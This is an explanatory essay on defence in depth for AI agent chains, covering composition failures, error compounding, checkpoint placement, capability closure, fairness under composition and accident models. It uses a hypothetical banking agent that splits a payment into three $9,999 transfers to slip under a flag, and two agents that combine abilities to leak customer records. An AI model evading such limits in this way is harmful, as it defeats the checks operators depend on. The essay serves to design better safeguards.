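# Defence in depth for AI agents: how chains of correct steps cause harm and which checks between steps catch it

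## What an agent chain is and how correct steps can add up to harm

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, with a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) making some or all of the decisions. An agent might look up an order, book a flight, edit a file or publish a message, and it uses the result of one action to prepare the next. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most AI safety methods date from systems that only generated text or images, where a reviewer could judge each output by itself. An agent's actions need to be judged as a sequence, because a sequence can do harm that none of its parts would do alone.

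A step is one operation, such as classifying a text, drafting a reply or publishing it. Steps form a chain when each uses the output of earlier ones, and a hand-off is the point where one step's output becomes another's input. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* gives a simple example in which a model writes an outline, a check compares the outline with set criteria, and the model then writes the document from it. Programmers fix the order of steps in such a design, which Anthropic calls a workflow. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model chooses its own next action. In everyday usage "agent" covers both, and both pass results along a chain. Engineers can list every hand-off in a workflow before it runs, but they can identify a self-directed agent's hand-offs only as it works.

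### A hotel company's automatic replies

Suppose a hotel company wants to thank guests who praise it in public. Its engineers build a chain of five steps. A program collects public posts that contain the company's name. A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts by the attitude they express, labels each post positive, neutral or negative and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A selection rule keeps the positive posts that score above 0.95. A language model drafts a short, cheerful thank-you, and another program publishes the draft under the guest's post.

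Each step has a local check, a test that evaluates that step alone, using only its input and output. The drafting step's check includes a toxicity filter, a classifier that flags insults, threats and obscenity.

A guest writes, "My father died at your hotel on Tuesday night. The porter sat with me until morning and everyone was so kind. Thank you." A few minutes later, the company's reply appears underneath, "So glad you enjoyed your stay!"

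| Step | What happens to the post | What the local check receives, and its verdict | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | The program finds the company's name and stores the text | Search term and post. The name is there: pass | The guest's booking, and her calls to reception that night |
| Classify | The classifier returns "positive", 0.97 | Post and label. The writer praises the staff: pass | Everything in the post except its attitude to the hotel, so the death as well |
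| Select | The rule keeps the post | Score and threshold. 0.97 exceeds 0.95: pass | How the post earned its score |
| Draft | The model writes "So glad you enjoyed your stay!" | Label, first name and draft. The draft is polite and the toxicity filter finds nothing: pass | That the draft rests on a guess about why the guest was grateful |
| Publish | The program places the reply under the post | Draft, address of the post and account permissions. All in order: pass | The chance to withhold the reply before anyone reads it |

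The harmful loss of information happens between classification and drafting. The engineers had the classifier pass on a label, a score, the guest's first name and the address of her post, but not the post's text. This was reasonable, since the selection rule needs only a number. But the drafting model then has to guess what prompted the praise, and people usually praise a hotel because they had a pleasant stay.

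The label indicates whether the writer speaks well of the hotel, but the drafting step uses it to decide whether the writer is happy. The two match in nearly all hotel reviews, so a test on a few hundred ordinary posts could easily have shown nothing wrong.

If the drafting model had received the whole post, it would probably have written a different reply. The toxicity filter would not have caught this reply either way, because it contains no insult. The reply is cruel only as a response to that post, and no local check in the chain received both.

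### Where the missing facts are, and what can read them

Both texts do appear together in the trajectory, which is the full record of every input, decision, action and result in a run, in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of one attempt at a task. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls (its requests to other programs) and reasoning steps.

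Anthropic distinguishes an agent's trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so a careful tester checks the database. The agent chain in the hotel example would pass that test too, because its log records a published reply and the reply exists. Checking that an agent did what it set out to do therefore doesn't establish whether it should have done it.

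A checkpoint is any check between steps that can stop, change or delay what follows. Anthropic's guide calls a programmed checkpoint a "gate", and also describes agents that pause at checkpoints for human feedback. A checkpoint can be very narrow, such as a gate that counts the characters in a draft. A trajectory check is a checkpoint that examines the steps so far as a whole. François and colleagues call for classifiers that do this for agents that browse the web, and suggest that one way to build them is to have a second model monitor the first one's actions.

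Engineers can build a check from fixed rules or from a model. A rule layer always gives the same verdict on the same input. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that decides whether an action or a whole trajectory is acceptable. According to Anthropic's account of automated grading, coded tests are fast, cheap and reproducible but break on variations their makers did not foresee, while model-based grading handles nuance but varies from run to run and needs calibration against human graders.

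Suppose the hotel company adds a rule that blocks replies to any post containing the word "died". The rule stops the reply to this guest, but it lets through the reply to a guest who writes "we lost Dad on Tuesday" and blocks a harmless thank-you to someone who "nearly died laughing" at the quiz night. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. A reader needs both figures to judge a check, because a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

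### Compounding errors and composition failures

The same chain can fail in a different way if the post is sarcastic. Suppose a guest writes, "Fantastic stay. Loved the cockroach that joined us for breakfast. Ten out of ten!" The classifier mislabels the post as "positive", and every later step works correctly from that false premise. The selection rule makes the post more likely to be chosen, because sarcasm imitates extravagant praise and so earns a high score. The wrong label would have been harmless in an internal table, but three steps later it leads the company to publicly thank a guest for a complaint about vermin.

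A compounding error occurs when one step is wrong and later steps pass the mistake on or make it worse. Anthropic lists the potential for compounding errors among the drawbacks of autonomous agents, and even small error rates add up over a long chain.

The bereaved guest's case is a composition failure, in which every step meets its own specification but the combined result is harmful. Safety engineers made a similar distinction well before language models existed. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* divides accidents into those caused by the failure of individual components and those caused by bad interactions between components that have not failed. The *STPA Primer*, which introduces a hazard analysis method built on this idea, calls them component failure accidents and component interaction accidents.

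Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. In the most likely account, the descent software mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software did what its requirements prescribed. Leveson argues that a single valve can be shown to be reliable, meaning that it performs as specified, but that its safety has no meaning apart from the plant around it. The same applies to the hotel's toxicity filter. Its tests measure how well it finds insults, but not whether a chain that contains it treats guests decently.

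The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rough way to tell the two apart is to replace the suspect output with the correct one and run the chain again. With the cockroach post correctly marked as negative, the selection rule drops it and no reply appears, so a better classifier, or a better local check on the classifier, solves the problem. In the bereaved guest's case there is no wrong output to replace, because a perfect sentiment classifier would also return "positive".

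Whether a case is a composition failure or a compounding error depends on how the steps are specified. If the company had defined "positive" as "suitable for a cheerful public reply", the label on the bereaved guest's post would have been a mistake and her case a compounding error. Some composition failures can therefore become ordinary, checkable errors once an engineer has understood them and rewritten a step's specification. This is difficult to do in advance, for situations nobody has thought of yet.

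A composition failure can also happen without a badly judged reply. Suppose a river floods a town and the company's hotels take in several thousand people. Many post their thanks, and the chain answers each of them with "Thank you for your kind words!" Each reply is acceptable on its own, but several thousand in an evening bury posts from relatives looking for missing people and from hotels announcing which entrances are open. A trajectory check might miss this too if every post starts its own run, because each trajectory then contains a single harmless reply. Catching it requires a check that counts replies across runs, such as a limit on replies per hour.

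François and colleagues describe a related case, also imagined, of a banking agent that may view balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each ability looks harmless, but together they let the agent schedule three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning instead of one $30,000 transfer that would have raised a flag. Splitting the transfer looks like a way around the limit, whereas nobody at the hotel company is trying to evade anything. In both cases, a check that examines only one payment or one reply would miss the combined effect.

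The last variant is feedback. The company rewords its replies to "Thank you for choosing us, everyone here loves our guests!", followed by the hotel's name. The collection step searches for public posts with that name, so it now finds the company's replies. The classifier scores them highly because they are very cheerful, the selection rule keeps them, and the chain posts thank-you replies to the company's own messages. Each new reply becomes material for the next round. All five steps still follow their specifications, because the search rule doesn't restrict who wrote a post. The chain lacks provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. If each post carried its author's name, one line of code could exclude the company's own posts and end the loop.

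### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers of dangerous systems seldom trust a single check. Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards, called layers, that a harmful action must pass, so that one layer's failure does not by itself lead to harm. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the military phrase to the First World War in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. The French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough at the front.

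The wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had "lines of defense" that ran from sealed fuel rods and shielding walls to a last-resort shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators. In a 1957 report, the Atomic Energy Commission reasoned that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 2016). Wellock dates the first apparent nuclear use of the term "defense in depth" to 1958. The NRC's current definition, in *Defense in depth*, requires "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used the term consistently.

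In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of the idea by comparing each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the layer's weaknesses, and they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident becomes possible when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard pass through all of them.

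Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount in *Good and bad reasons* that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall contributed the idea of defence in depth to the Swiss cheese model and sketched its overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987. By their account, Reason added the holes, and Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later proposed the comparison to cheese.

Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have built in, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason first called these "latent errors". Larouzee and Le Coze report that he changed the term on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create such a weakness without being an error. The hotel engineers' decision to pass on the label without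 the text fits that description.

Developers of AI agents have adopted the Swiss cheese model. In Anthropic's guide to evaluation, the slices are automated tests, monitoring, user feedback and human review, and one method catches what another misses. The layers give less protection if they tend to fail together. In health care, the holes line up more often than they would if the layers failed independently, according to *Swiss cheese model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

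The hotel example shows a more basic problem. Suppose that after the guest's complaint the company adds more checks of the kind it already has: a second sentiment classifier from another supplier, a second toxicity filter, and a model that rates drafts for politeness. The new classifier may well catch the sarcastic post about the cockroach, since two classifiers can disagree about sarcasm. But the reply to the bereaved guest still gets through, because both classifiers correctly label her post "positive" and the filters and the politeness model never receive it. A later check can catch a hazard that an earlier one missed only if it has the information that would reveal the hazard, and checks that each look at one step at a time may not have it.

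## How small errors multiply along a chain

A mistake like the wrong label on the cockroach post can happen at any step in the hotel chain, so the whole chain goes wrong more often than any single step.

### The product rule

Suppose each step is right with probability p, and a reply is right only if every step behind it was right. The first step handles a share p of posts correctly, and the second handles a share p of those correctly, which leaves p × p. Each further step multiplies the result by p, so a chain of n steps is right with probability p^n. Reliability engineers call this Lusser's law. It assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.

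Suppose 1,000 posts a day go through all five of the hotel company's steps and each step is right 98% of the time. About 904 replies are right (0.98^5 is 0.904) and 96 are flawed, so an error rate of 2% per step becomes nearly 10% for the chain.

Longer chains are much more likely to fail. At 99% accuracy per step, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates a success rate of 90.4% for 10 steps and 36.6% for 100. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that such a chain becomes more likely to fail than succeed at 69 steps. When errors are rare, the success rate depends almost entirely on the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the error rate allows a chain about twice as long with the same chance of success.

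### A checkpoint before publication

The company now adds a checkpoint just before the publishing program sends a prepared reply. Suppose the checkpoint catches 80% of flawed replies and wrongly stops 2% of good ones. It then stops 77 of the 96 flawed replies and 18 of the 904 good ones. The 19 flawed replies that get through make up about 2% of those published, which is roughly the error rate of a single step.

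Good replies outnumber flawed ones by more than nine to one, so even with a low false alarm rate, many of the held replies are good, in this case 18 out of 95. If the company improved every step to 99.8%, only 10 replies a day would be flawed. The same checkpoint would catch 8 of them and hold 20 good ones, so most of the held replies would be false alarms.

Holding a good reply costs the company one thank-you. A check that rewrites whatever it flags can do more damage, because it can spoil correct work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the product rule to this case. Let c be the share of errors that the check catches, r the share of caught errors that it fixes, f the false alarm rate, and b the share of false alarms in which the rewrite damages a correct result. The probability that a step's result is right after the check is

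p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The first term covers correct results that survive the check, and the second covers errors that it repairs. The check helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. If c = 80%, r = 75% and f = 2%, a check on a step that is right 98% of the time helps as long as its rewrites spoil fewer than about 61% of the good results it flags. On a step that is right 99.8% of the time, the limit falls to 6% because there are far fewer errors to repair.

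Real checks can be much weaker than this. In a spreadsheet agent made by Dastidar's company, the check caught about 20% of errors and fixed about 75% of those, with no observed damage from false alarms. A check of that quality after every step of the hotel chain would reduce the 96 flawed replies to about 82.

### Where to put the checkpoint

The checkpoint can catch mistakes from all five steps if it comes at the last moment. If the company moves it earlier, the checkpoint can catch only the mistakes made before that point. In the table, its catch rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 2% in every position.

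| Position of the checkpoint | Flawed items caught | Good items held | Flawed replies published |
|---|---|---|---|
| After classification | 32 | 19 | 63 |
| After drafting | 62 | 18 | 34 |
| Just before the reply goes live | 77 | 18 | 19 |

In exchange, the early checkpoint saves work by removing 51 posts before the language model drafts anything, while the late one discards drafts that the company has already paid for. The saving hardly matters for a one-line thank-you, but it matters when later steps are expensive. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns written problems into optimisation programs, checks its formulation before it writes and debugs code. Each check uses a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far fewer than repeated debugging would.

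Mistakes may also be easier to catch early, because later steps can disguise them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that extracts figures from company filings, calculates changes, writes a report and reviews it. They inserted 346 false figures after the first agent. A program that compared figures with the source data found 91.9% of the false ones at that point but only 67.1% in the final report, where many had become percentages or prose.

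Checks at the three hand-offs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the false figures, respectively. The 10.7% understates how well late checking works, because only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text by then. With all three checks, 16.2% of the false figures reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with none. But the end check could only flag errors, not correct them or stop the report, so the comparison doesn't show how well a late check that could block the report would do.

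For the hotel company, the checkpoint after classification would do better than the late checkpoint only if the late one's catch rate fell from 80% to below about 34%. A drop of the size Singh and Pawar measured would not be enough.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how many mistakes reach it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for when to check a step's input. Let μ be the probability that the input is already wrong, g the probability that the step makes a new error, ρ the share of wrong inputs that the check corrects, and λ the cost of a wrong result. The check is worthwhile if it costs less than λ(1 − g)μρ. The factor 1 − g is included because correcting the input doesn't help if the step then makes its own error.

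Three steps can go wrong before a post reaches the drafting step, so μ is 5.9%. With g at 2% and ρ at 80%, the check is worth up to 4.6% of the cost of a flawed reply, or 46 cents per post if a flawed reply costs the company $10. Even a perfect check cannot reduce the drafting model's own 2% error rate. Some checks cost far more than the step they examine. *Sherlock* (2025) found that checking a single output can increase cost by up to 53 times and running time by up to 29 times.

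### Many workers and one reviewer

The same arithmetic applies when agents work side by side. Suppose n workers each handle a separate subtask, and a program merges their results. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, defines the error amplification factor A as the probability that the merged result fails, divided by the probability p that a single worker fails. The model assumes that workers err independently and that one surviving error ruins the result. All n workers are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so

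A = [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p ≤ n

The upper limit holds because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, which here is np.

Now add a hub, a coordinator that reads every worker's output before the merge and removes a share d of the errors. An error gets through only if a worker makes it and the hub misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − d). Putting that in place of p in the numerator gives

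A = [1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n] / p ≤ n(1 − d)

Both limits are close to the exact values when errors are rare. Multiplying out (1 − x)^n gives 1 − nx plus terms in x² and higher powers, which are negligible when nx is much smaller than 1. So 1 − (1 − x)^n is approximately nx. Dividing this by p gives n when x is p, and n(1 − d) when x is p(1 − d).

In Banu's example, three workers each write part of a software change, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The merged change fails 27.1% of the time, which is 2.71 times one worker's error rate, so A is 2.71. A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers the failure rate to about 14.3% and A to 1.43. For five workers with the hotel chain's 2% error rate, A is 4.8, and a hub that catches 80% of errors lowers it to about 1.

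The approximation breaks down when n or p is large. With 100 workers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 100, but A cannot exceed 10 because the failure rate cannot exceed 100%. The model also uses the same d for every subtask and leaves out the hub's false alarms. Measured amplification factors average over many kinds of task, and Banu warns against treating them as estimates of n or d.

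### How real chains depart from the formula

Errors often occur together. Suppose all five hotel steps make errors on the same 2% of posts, perhaps those written in heavy dialect. The chain then produces 20 flawed replies, instead of the 96 expected if errors were independent. If no two errors fell on the same post, it would produce 100. The true number must lie between 20 and 100, so the estimate of 96 is close to the worst case.

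Huseby and Dahl prove in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo lecture course, that when parts tend to work or fail together, assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a chain in which every part must work. The same assumption overestimates reliability for backups, where one working part is enough. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims the opposite for long agent tasks, arguing that correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more between runs. Correlation does increase this variation, but at the same average error rate it also produces more runs with no failures.

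In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of linked programming-interface tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks when it did them singly. If errors were independent, it would complete 20 in a row about 35% of the time, but it achieved 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from lenient grading, because a chain could pass despite an early error if no later step depended on it. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to correlated competence, meaning that a model that does well on the early parts of a task tends to do well on the later parts too.

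Agents can also repair their mistakes. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing permanently. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that finding and fixing errors can matter as much as avoiding them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4, which more often repeated actions that had failed.

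It is harder to establish whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's data fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. A constant chance of failure is the product rule in continuous form, and Ord took the fit as a sign that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that every model's failure rate fell over the course of a task.

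But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. Its chance of getting through an hour appears to rise from 70% in the first to 76% in the second (53/70), although neither kind of task became easier as it went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves of this kind cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

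Zhao also gave two models the same problem in a short version and a version with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the shared first steps was lower in the longer version. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. Accuracy measured on short chains can therefore overstate accuracy on long ones, even without counting any effect of a model's earlier errors on its later work.

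The product rule can handle all this if p can differ at each step and stands for the chance that the step is right given that every earlier step was right. Multiplying those probabilities gives the exact chance of a run without errors, even if the steps aren't independent. But engineers can only measure them by running the whole chain, and their accuracy figures usually come from testing each step alone.

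The formula also gives every error the same weight. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) instead grades each run by the severity of its errors. Of 30 runs, 22 had no errors, 4 had benign errors and 4 had silent errors, which affect the result without an obvious sign such as a physically impossible value. The success rate is 73% if every error counts as a failure and 87% if benign errors don't.

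Suppose 90 of the hotel company's 96 flawed replies are merely clumsy and 6 are hurtful. A checkpoint that catches 77 of the clumsy replies and none of the hurtful ones still has a catch rate of 80%.

### Why accuracy does not prevent composition failures

The formula doesn't account for the reply to the bereaved guest, "So glad you enjoyed your stay!", because every step behind it was correct by its own specification. If p is 1, p^n is 1 for a chain of any length, so the formula predicts that 1,000 out of 1,000 replies will be correct, including this one.

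More accurate steps could make matters slightly worse. Suppose three posts a day come from guests who are both grateful and grieving. At 98% accuracy per step, each of these posts has about a 10% chance of an error somewhere in the chain, and an error can stop the cheerful thank-you from being sent, for instance if the classifier mislabels the post as negative. With perfect steps, all three guests would receive the thank-you.

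The checkpoint calculation has the same gap because it counts the reply to the bereaved guest among the 904 good ones. Stopping that reply would register as a false alarm. If the company measures the checkpoint's catch rate by planting wrong labels and botched drafts, a score of 80% doesn't show whether the checkpoint would stop a reply like this one. To test that, the company would need cases in which every step is correct and a person has judged the reply by how the guest would take it.

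## Why a chain of correct steps can still be unsafe

Proving that each step is safe before connecting it to the others does not generally prevent composition failures. Work on the logic of agents' capabilities, on fair algorithms and on industrial accidents explains why, and under what conditions the approach succeeds.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Suppose a company runs two agents. One can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company. The other can email anyone but cannot open the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if they can pass text to each other, they can do it together.

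Spera (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of case in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A capability is something an agent can do or obtain, and a rule specifies which capabilities together produce another. An agent's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach by starting with those it has and applying the rules repeatedly, adding each result, until nothing new appears. Spera defines an agent as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

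The smallest counterexample to the idea that safe capabilities stay safe when combined has three capabilities and one rule. The capabilities are reading the records, sending outside email, and leaking the records, and only the last is forbidden. The rule is that an agent that can do the first two can also do the third.

1. The first agent has only u₁. The rule also requires u₂, so it doesn't apply. The closure is {u₁}, and the agent is safe.
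2. The second agent has only u₂. The rule also requires u₁, so the closure is {u₂}, and this agent is safe too.
3. Together the agents have u₁ and u₂. The rule now applies, the closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, and the pair is unsafe.

Engineers often draw capabilities as a graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. This kind of failure cannot occur in such a graph. If two agents can reach f together, a path of arrows leads to f from a single capability that one of them already had, so that agent was unsafe by itself.

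The graph of the leak has no arrow from u₁ to f, because reading the records isn't enough to leak them, and none from u₂ to f either. A reviewer who checks every arrow will find no route to the leak. Adding the two arrows would also be wrong, because it would make each agent look dangerous alone. Spera acknowledges that an engineer can add a node for "u₁ and u₂ together", but the engineer has to notice the combination first.

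Testing the agents in pairs would catch this leak, but it would miss one that takes three agents. Suppose the records are encrypted and a third agent holds the key. Any two of the agents would lack either the records, the key or the means of sending data, so leaking readable records would take all three.

Spera notes that the underlying idea is old. Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied attackers who combine permissions that are harmless on their own. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to agents and work out what it implies for checking them.

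An engineer can still check the whole system by pooling all the agents' capabilities and computing one closure, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule set. Spera also shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, one that would become safe if it lost any single member. In the first example, that set is {u₁, u₂}. A company could list these sets in advance and compare each new group of agents with the list, although the list can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

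The definition gives a fast way to decide whether a given set is minimal, which is to compute the closure of the whole set and then compute it again with each member left out in turn. Spera nevertheless classes this problem as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist.

A bigger obstacle is writing the rules, because the closure reveals the leak only if somebody has already recorded that reading and emailing together make one possible. The model also describes what agents could do, so it counts the pair as unsafe even if neither ever attempts a leak.

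### Fair stages with unfair results

In Spera's model, agents either can or cannot reach a forbidden result. Fairness comes in degrees, so fairness research can also show how much harm correct stages can do together.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. If p_u and p_v are the chances that persons u and v get a favourable result, then

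|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

where D(u, v) measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for the task, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and an employer and a furniture shop bid for it. Two visitors are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each half the time. One visitor has just moved house, so the shop bids for her 80% of the time and for the other visitor 20%. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. But if the shop wins whenever both bid, the visitor who moved sees the job advertisement only 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), and the other visitor sees it 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

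Dwork and Ilvento prove that this problem doesn't depend on who wins ties. For any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, and any method of choosing between competing bids, some pair of individually fair classifiers gives an unfair result. They also show that unfair parts can sometimes make a fair system. Testing the parts alone therefore cannot establish whether the system is fair.

The problem can be worse in a pipeline, where only the people selected at one stage reach the next. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that hires a team and later promotes someone from it. Hiring is fair if similarly qualified applicants have similar chances of joining the team, and promotion is fair if similarly qualified teammates have similar chances of being promoted.

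Suppose the company divides all its applicants into teams and hires one team at random, so every applicant has the same chance of a job. It then gives everyone it hired top marks if they are team 7, and zero if they are any other team, so teammates are always treated equally. But an applicant on team 7 is certain of top marks if hired, while an identical applicant on another team is certain of zero.

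That is the largest possible gap, and two stages are enough to produce it. The second stage's fairness condition compares only teammates, and these two applicants can never be teammates, so nothing limits how differently that stage treats them. By contrast, when a series of fair classifiers judges each person separately for the same task, unfairness grows only gradually with the number of decisions.

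A more ordinary promotion rule can also cause harm. Suppose the company promotes one person per team and gives the best-qualified people the highest chance it can, provided that the chances of any two teammates differ by no more than their qualifications do. Dwork and colleagues apply this rule to two possible teams.

| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
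|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

If Alice's chance is x, Eve's is also x, Bob's must be at least x − 0.1 and Charlie's at least x − 0.3, while Dan's can be zero. The chances must add up to 1, so 4x − 0.4 = 1 and x is 0.35. The same reasoning for Frank's team gives 3x − 0.7 = 1, so his chance is about 0.57. Frank is exactly as qualified as Alice and Eve, but no one else on his team is equally qualified. George has a better chance than Bob despite being less qualified.

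The company can create such teams with good intentions. Suppose it has struggled to retain talented employees from a minority group, so it places them together for mutual support and spreads talented majority employees across the other teams. Alice and Eve now compete with each other for promotion, while Frank has no such rival.

Separating them would not help under every pay rule. If the company instead pays team members equal bonuses based on their team's average qualification, Alice and Eve receive 60 each and Frank receives 40, so separation would hurt minority employees. Whether the hiring rule is fair therefore depends on a pay rule that someone else may write years later.

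One auditor may find that equally qualified applicants have equal chances of being hired, while another compares teammates' chances of promotion and finds every difference within the limit. Neither has compared the promotion chances of similar employees on different teams. Comparing the teams' average quality doesn't solve the problem either, because a hostile employer can pair nearly every minority employee with a slightly better-qualified majority colleague. To find the unfairness, an auditor has to compare similar applicants' chances across the whole pipeline, including the teams they might have joined.

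### Accidents in which every part works

Accident researchers reached a similar conclusion by studying past losses. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson proposed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). One of its motivating cases is an accident at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water.

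The programmers were told to make the computer leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor. The computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low setting, as required. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

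STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, keeps a model of the state of a process, gives commands based on that model and updates the model from feedback. The system has to stay within constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure. Accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce those constraints, whether because a part breaks, something outside the system disturbs it, or working parts interact badly.

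Investigators who see an accident as a series of failed barriers look for those barriers, then repair them or add another. This helps little when the barriers worked. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. The plant had standard defence in depth, including alarms, pressure relief valves and a flare to burn off waste gas.

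While operators were restarting a reactor at Moerdijk, an unexpected chemical reaction produced gas and raised the pressure. A protective system then closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The Swiss cheese model, in which each slice either stops a hazard or lets it through, doesn't account for a safeguard against one hazard that makes another worse.

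Reason's latent conditions include design flaws, so an investigator using his Swiss cheese model could describe the closure of the flare route as a hole that the designers had left. The contrast is therefore less sharp than Leveson suggests in *Safety III* (2020), which places the model among the linear chain-of-failure models.

The main difference is that investigators next ask which constraint nobody enforced and why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. At Moerdijk, designers and operators believed the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it. Tests had originally supported this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

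In *Safety III*, Leveson explains when engineers can study the parts of a system separately and combine the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. They must also be free of feedback loops and nonlinear interactions, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions between parts one pair at a time. For example, engineers can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but nobody can predict a traffic jam by studying cars individually.

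The cases above fail it too. The effect of the promotion rule depends on how the hiring rule forms teams, and the leak of encrypted records involves three agents at once. The hotel company's replies to its own replies are a feedback loop.

STAMP is a way of analysing accidents. Leveson presents its usefulness as a hypothesis, not a proven result like the theorems on capabilities and fairness. Its support comes largely from case studies, and an analyst who looks for bad interactions is likely to find some. Its practical value depends on whether it helps engineers find hazards before an accident. Engineers now use STPA, a related hazard analysis method, on software built around language models, as in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026).

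### The objection from better specifications

A sceptic could argue that if a chain of steps causes harm, somebody must have specified one of the steps badly. Composition failures would then be ordinary specification errors, and the remedy would be to write better specifications and check each step against them.

Leveson's own work supports part of this. She attributes most losses involving software to errors in its requirements. A better specification for the computer alone could have prevented the English reactor accident by telling it to finish increasing the cooling water before it froze the controls. The computer controlled both the catalyst and the water, so it could have followed that instruction without help from any other component.

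Other cases are harder because the agent taking the step never receives the information it needs. Suppose the company orders its email agent never to send information from customer records. The other agent passes it the sentence "Three guests in Leeds have disputed their bills." The email agent can't tell from this sentence whether it came from a confidential record or a newspaper. It can follow the order reliably only if the other agent labels what it passes on, so the company has to change the hand-off as well.

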